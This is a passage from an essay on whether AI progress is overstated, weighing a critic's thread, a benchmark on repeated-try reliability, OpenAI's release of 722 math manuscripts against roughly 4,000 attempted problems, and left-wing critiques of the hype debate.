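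Models can also be unreliable on questions they can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time.

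Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong, so models should do better on everyday questions of similar difficulty. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. Someone who only types questions into a chatbot will see fewer of these errors than someone who asks it to read a chart.

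### Do companies and the press overstate progress?

Giansiracusa argues that talk of godlike AI exaggerates what the systems can do and gives their makers free advertising. In his thread, he applied this even to warnings. The New York Times essay had compared AI experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe with engineers' estimates that a plane will crash. He replied that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers" from people who benefit when AI looks powerful. His point about the evidence is a fair criticism of the comparison, but his point about motive is weaker, since a motive to exaggerate a danger doesn't show that the danger is small.

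Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, offers some support for Giansiracusa's account of how hype spreads. Bareis studied company websites, blog posts and interviews by Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles about chatbots, and traced the hype to an interplay between well-placed promoters and a media frenzy. Part of the hype was presenting language models as sources of knowledge, which is roughly the mistake Giansiracusa had warned about with AI search engines.

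A more recent case offers evidence both for and against his claims. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* by Retraction Watch (October 2026).

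The release should have embarrassed anyone who had dismissed AI mathematics as hype. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, and human mathematicians publish errors too. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Riehl had asked for this in 2025, when she wrote that she would never trust a language model's proof that she could not verify herself.

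The figure of 722 makes a good headline, but it needs to be compared with the number of problems attempted. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So OpenAI reported progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but a reader who sees only the successes could easily imagine a much higher one. Giansiracusa had made a similar complaint about election falsehoods. Roughly 400 papers also came without checkable code, and reading them would take one expert about eight years at a week per paper.

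Critics of the sceptics say the sceptics' predictions have held up poorly. The early blog post *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us* mocked pundits unimpressed by ChatGPT's high-school-level prose, and forecast PhD-level text within a few years. That was a good forecast. In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman describes a pattern in which a company claims its AI can do something, a sceptic shows that it can't, and a year later it can.

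The sceptic is the economist Gary Smith, who used a puzzle about altered chess. If the knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves, only the look of the pieces changes. OpenAI's o1 model missed this and wrote at length about the supposed new strategies. A reader then replied to Gelman that a newer OpenAI model had spotted the trick at once. Another reader found that the fast version of Google's Gemini 3 still failed, and warned that the puzzle was by then online, where a chatbot could find the answer.

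Neither the blog post nor Gelman mentions Giansiracusa, and the charge fits him only in part. In the thread he said that AI might run into limits because developers were already training on most of the text people have written. When asked whether ability would keep growing or level off, he answered, "They might, they might not". Ability has kept growing, partly because developers found other things to train on, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers. His description of chatbots as "fun new apps" that would make many tasks more efficient now looks much too modest. But he was arguing that they should not be ranked above antibiotics and electricity, which is still a reasonable position.

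In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, Bachman asks whether critics of hype are answering a real claim or "a convenient caricature". This question is also aimed at critics in general, and it poses little problem for Giansiracusa's thread, where he quotes the essay line by line and praises the parts he agrees with.

Blix and Glimmer raise a different objection, from the left, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They accept that there is plenty of hype but argue that exposing it doesn't explain AI's main harms, because many of them don't depend on whether the AI works as advertised. One example is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreign students. If the software flags the wrong people, the errors may even help the government frighten critics into silence, because nobody can be sure they are safe. In another example, an employer can use the threat of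 replacement to hold down pay even if the AI would do the job worse, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market without being better made.

Blix and Glimmer name Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two well-known critics of AI hype, but not Giansiracusa. He partly agrees with Blix and Glimmer on this question. In response to the New York Times essay's question about whether people could align AI with human interests, Giansiracusa wrote that chatbots would be "plenty aligned with the profits of the tech giants", and that the real issue was whom they would benefit. He still thought the exaggeration was itself harmful, because it distracted readers from the essay's case for safety checks before release.
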